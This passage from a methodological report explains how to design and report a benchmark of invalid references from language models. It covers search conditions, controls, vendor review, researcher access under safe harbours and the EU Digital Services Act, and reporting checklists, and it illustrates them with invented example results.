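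| Shared search and chat interface | Little of use, because the search system and the product both change | The cause of any difference |

The conditions also help to explain a gap between vendors. Suppose two models have the following invalid rates.

| Condition | Model A | Model B | A's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 30% | 24% | −6 |
| Shared search | 8% | 9% | 1 |
| Native search | 6% | 12% | 6 |
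| Chat interface (80 topics) | 9% | 10% | 1 |

Model B is better at recalling references. With the shared tool the two are nearly level, and with native search A leads by six points. The contribution of the vendors' own search systems to that lead is

A's lead with native search − A's lead with shared search = 6 − 1 = 5 points

A's vendor could therefore advertise better references, but it would be wrong to attribute them to better recall. The lead in the apps is one point, which is well within the margin of error for 80 topics, so a student has no good reason here to prefer either app.

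### Controls

The researchers run all four conditions for a topic on the same day and finish the test within two weeks, so that every system searches roughly the same web. They request dated model versions and check which version answered. In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026), the author requested gpt-4o and confirmed from a field in the API's reply that gpt-4o-2024-08-06 had answered. A citation benchmark should save that field with every reply. For the apps, researchers can usually record only the product name, subscription plan and date.

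Testers also save the search log for each reply and report how often each system searched. They keep replies in the search conditions even when the model did not search, because models tend to skip the search for familiar papers. In the condition without search, any logged search means search was not successfully turned off.

The researchers keep each system at one reasoning level in all three API conditions. They choose the level closest to the app's default mode so that reasoning does not add to the gap between the app and the API. In a separate test with one topic from each of the 40 groups, each model answers at two other reasoning levels, first with search off and then with the same saved search results in the prompt. This adds 40 × 2 × 2 × 6 = 960 replies.

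The same checker, with the same matching threshold, judges every reference. For each system, people then recheck 200 rejected and 100 accepted references, divided equally among the four conditions. Two people judge each of these references without knowing which system produced it, and record whether the paper is relevant to the topic. This comes to 1,800 references, about 70% of the number that Xu and colleagues' assistants reviewed in a month.

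Two weeks before the run, the researchers send each vendor the settings for its own model and a sample prompt, but not the topics. The vendor may notice that a search tool will not activate or that a parameter no longer works. Vendors also make such mistakes themselves, as OpenAI did when it tested GPT-6 Astra. The researchers make the final decision on the settings and publish the correspondence. If a vendor does not reply, they go ahead with the run. A vendor could use the notice to improve its search or its app before the test, but it is hard to tune for topics it has not seen.

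If a system lacks one of the conditions, its cell in the results stays empty. Some vendors may offer no native search through their API. If those models were given a third party's search engine, as OpenRouter's newer tool does automatically, their "native search" result would be a second shared-search result. Researchers should compare two systems only under conditions that both have, and should not average a system's results across conditions. Pu and colleagues followed a similar rule with the Health mode, using only the 42 questions that activated it.

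### Permission to test the products

Researchers often lack permission to run the chat interface condition, because vendors' terms may forbid automated use. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a safe harbour for people who test systems in good faith under published rules. It would protect them from legal liability and from losing their accounts. Companies could promise this protection without waiting for legislation.

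*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that the agreement between a developer and an evaluator include a safe harbour covering only the agreed work. A university team comparing six apps would need six such agreements, so a public promise suits this design better. The burden on vendors would be small, because the reduced test sends 120 requests to each app. By comparison, Wang and colleagues put ChatGPT's audience at more than 900 million people a week.

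European law may provide another route. On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Search Engine Journal reports that OpenAI must give vetted researchers access for certain research on systemic risks. The company has until January 2027 to comply, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*.

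It is unclear whether invented references would count as such a risk, or whether access would include sending test prompts through the app. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, expect many questions about the designation to remain open until the Commission begins supervising the service. The designation also gives researchers no access to the other five apps.

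Pu and colleagues propose an API that reproduces the consumer product, which would make it practical to collect the full sample of 3,600 replies. Researchers would still have to check the API against the app. Wang and colleagues cite audits of other online platforms in which the data companies gave researchers did not always match what users saw.

Citation researchers may gain more from sending more requests than from getting access to a model's internals. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) simulated audits with different amounts of access, data and compute. For estimating how differently a model treated two groups, the number of queries and the auditor's computing power mattered more than access to the model's internals. Estimating an invalid rate is similar because it also averages over many outputs, but the target models in that test were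 small classifiers.

By contrast, access to the model's internals was decisive when the auditor had to detect whether a developer had reported the model's response to another input in place of the real one. Someone trying to confirm that a research API gives the same answers as the app may face a similar problem.

### What to report

Many papers omit even basic settings. Gringras and Salahshoor examined the full text of 4,766 papers that evaluate language models, and only 18.4% reported when the evaluation took place. Of the papers that tested models capable of reasoning, 21.2% reported whether reasoning was on. The sample included only papers with an accessible PDF and over-represented medicine and education.

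The proposed VERSIO-AI checklist has 13 items, and the design above already covers most of them, including the exact model version, access method, dates, reasoning, tools and number of runs. One item requires authors to state whether their claim concerns the frontier of AI, deployed systems or a particular tier of model, so a test of gpt-5.4-mini cannot support a claim about the frontier, however well the researchers configured the model.

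The checklist also shows two gaps in the design. The researchers have to explain why they chose a particular model from each vendor's range, and they need to consider adding a comparator, because the six systems can be compared only with one another. The first ten OpenAlex results for each topic would take little effort to collect and would show whether any system finds more relevant papers than an ordinary database search.

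Gringras and Salahshoor want journals to reject papers that omit the model version, the scope of the claim or the reasoning mode. Their separate template for journals uses the version and the date instead, and they have not yet reconciled the two. Citation tests need the date because search indexes change. VERSIO-AI has no item for how researchers score the answers, so a citation benchmark also has to report its checker, matching threshold and denominators.

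*A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science* (Feuerriegel and colleagues, 2026) introduces another checklist, GUIDE-LLM, with 14 core items. One item covers how the model was accessed and whether the requests were separate or part of a conversation. According to the item's explanation, reproduced in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), requests sent through different access paths may reach different models. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for chemical and biological evaluations, also covers resource limits, which in a citation test would include caps on searches and reply length.

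Researchers may have to report that they do not know. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) notes in its completed GUIDE-LLM checklist that ChatGPT's website does not reveal its system prompt. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) discloses in its completed GUIDE-LLM checklist that the researchers did not keep complete records of their API exchanges. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) recommends explaining any field left blank. "Not offered", "not disclosed" and "not tested" are better than a dash because they give the reason.

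The table below can be copied for each system and condition. The entries are invented and describe model A with native search.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Question and standard | Which API returns fewer invalid references with the vendor's own search? Vendor defaults |
| System | Model A, version 2027-01-10, the vendor's most capable public model |
| Access path | Vendor API; separate requests; no system prompt from the researchers |
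| Dates | February 1–14, 2027 |
| Request | 200 topics, three runs; ten references requested, fewer allowed; full prompt attached |
| Search | Native; used in 97% of replies; cap on searches not offered |
| Reasoning | "Medium", matched to the app's default; median 1,800 tokens |
| References | 6,000 requested: 5,280 valid, 337 invalid, 383 declined, missing or unreadable |
| Checker | Name, version, matching rule and threshold; 3 of 50 rejected references were real, 0 of 25 accepted ones were wrong |
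| Result | Invalid rate 6.0% (95% interval 4.6% to 7.4%, resampling topics); yield 88% |
| Vendor review | Vendor corrected one search parameter before the run |

### Rewording a vague claim

"Model A hallucinates fewer citations than model B" does not tell a reader which version of either model was tested, whether it could search, or what counted as a hallucination. With the invented results above, and a yield of 85% for model B, a researcher could write:

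In a February 2027 test on 200 topics in ten fields, 6% of model A's references were invalid, compared with 12% of model B's. Both models were used through their vendors' APIs with native search. For every 100 references requested, A supplied 88 valid ones and B supplied 85. Without search, B had the lower invalid rate, at 24% compared with 30% for A. On 80 topics in the chat apps, the difference was too small to establish which model was better.

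The exact versions and the checking rule can go in the table. If the abstract has room for only one sentence, it could state that model A returned fewer invalid references than model B when each used its own vendor's search, but more of them when neither could search.
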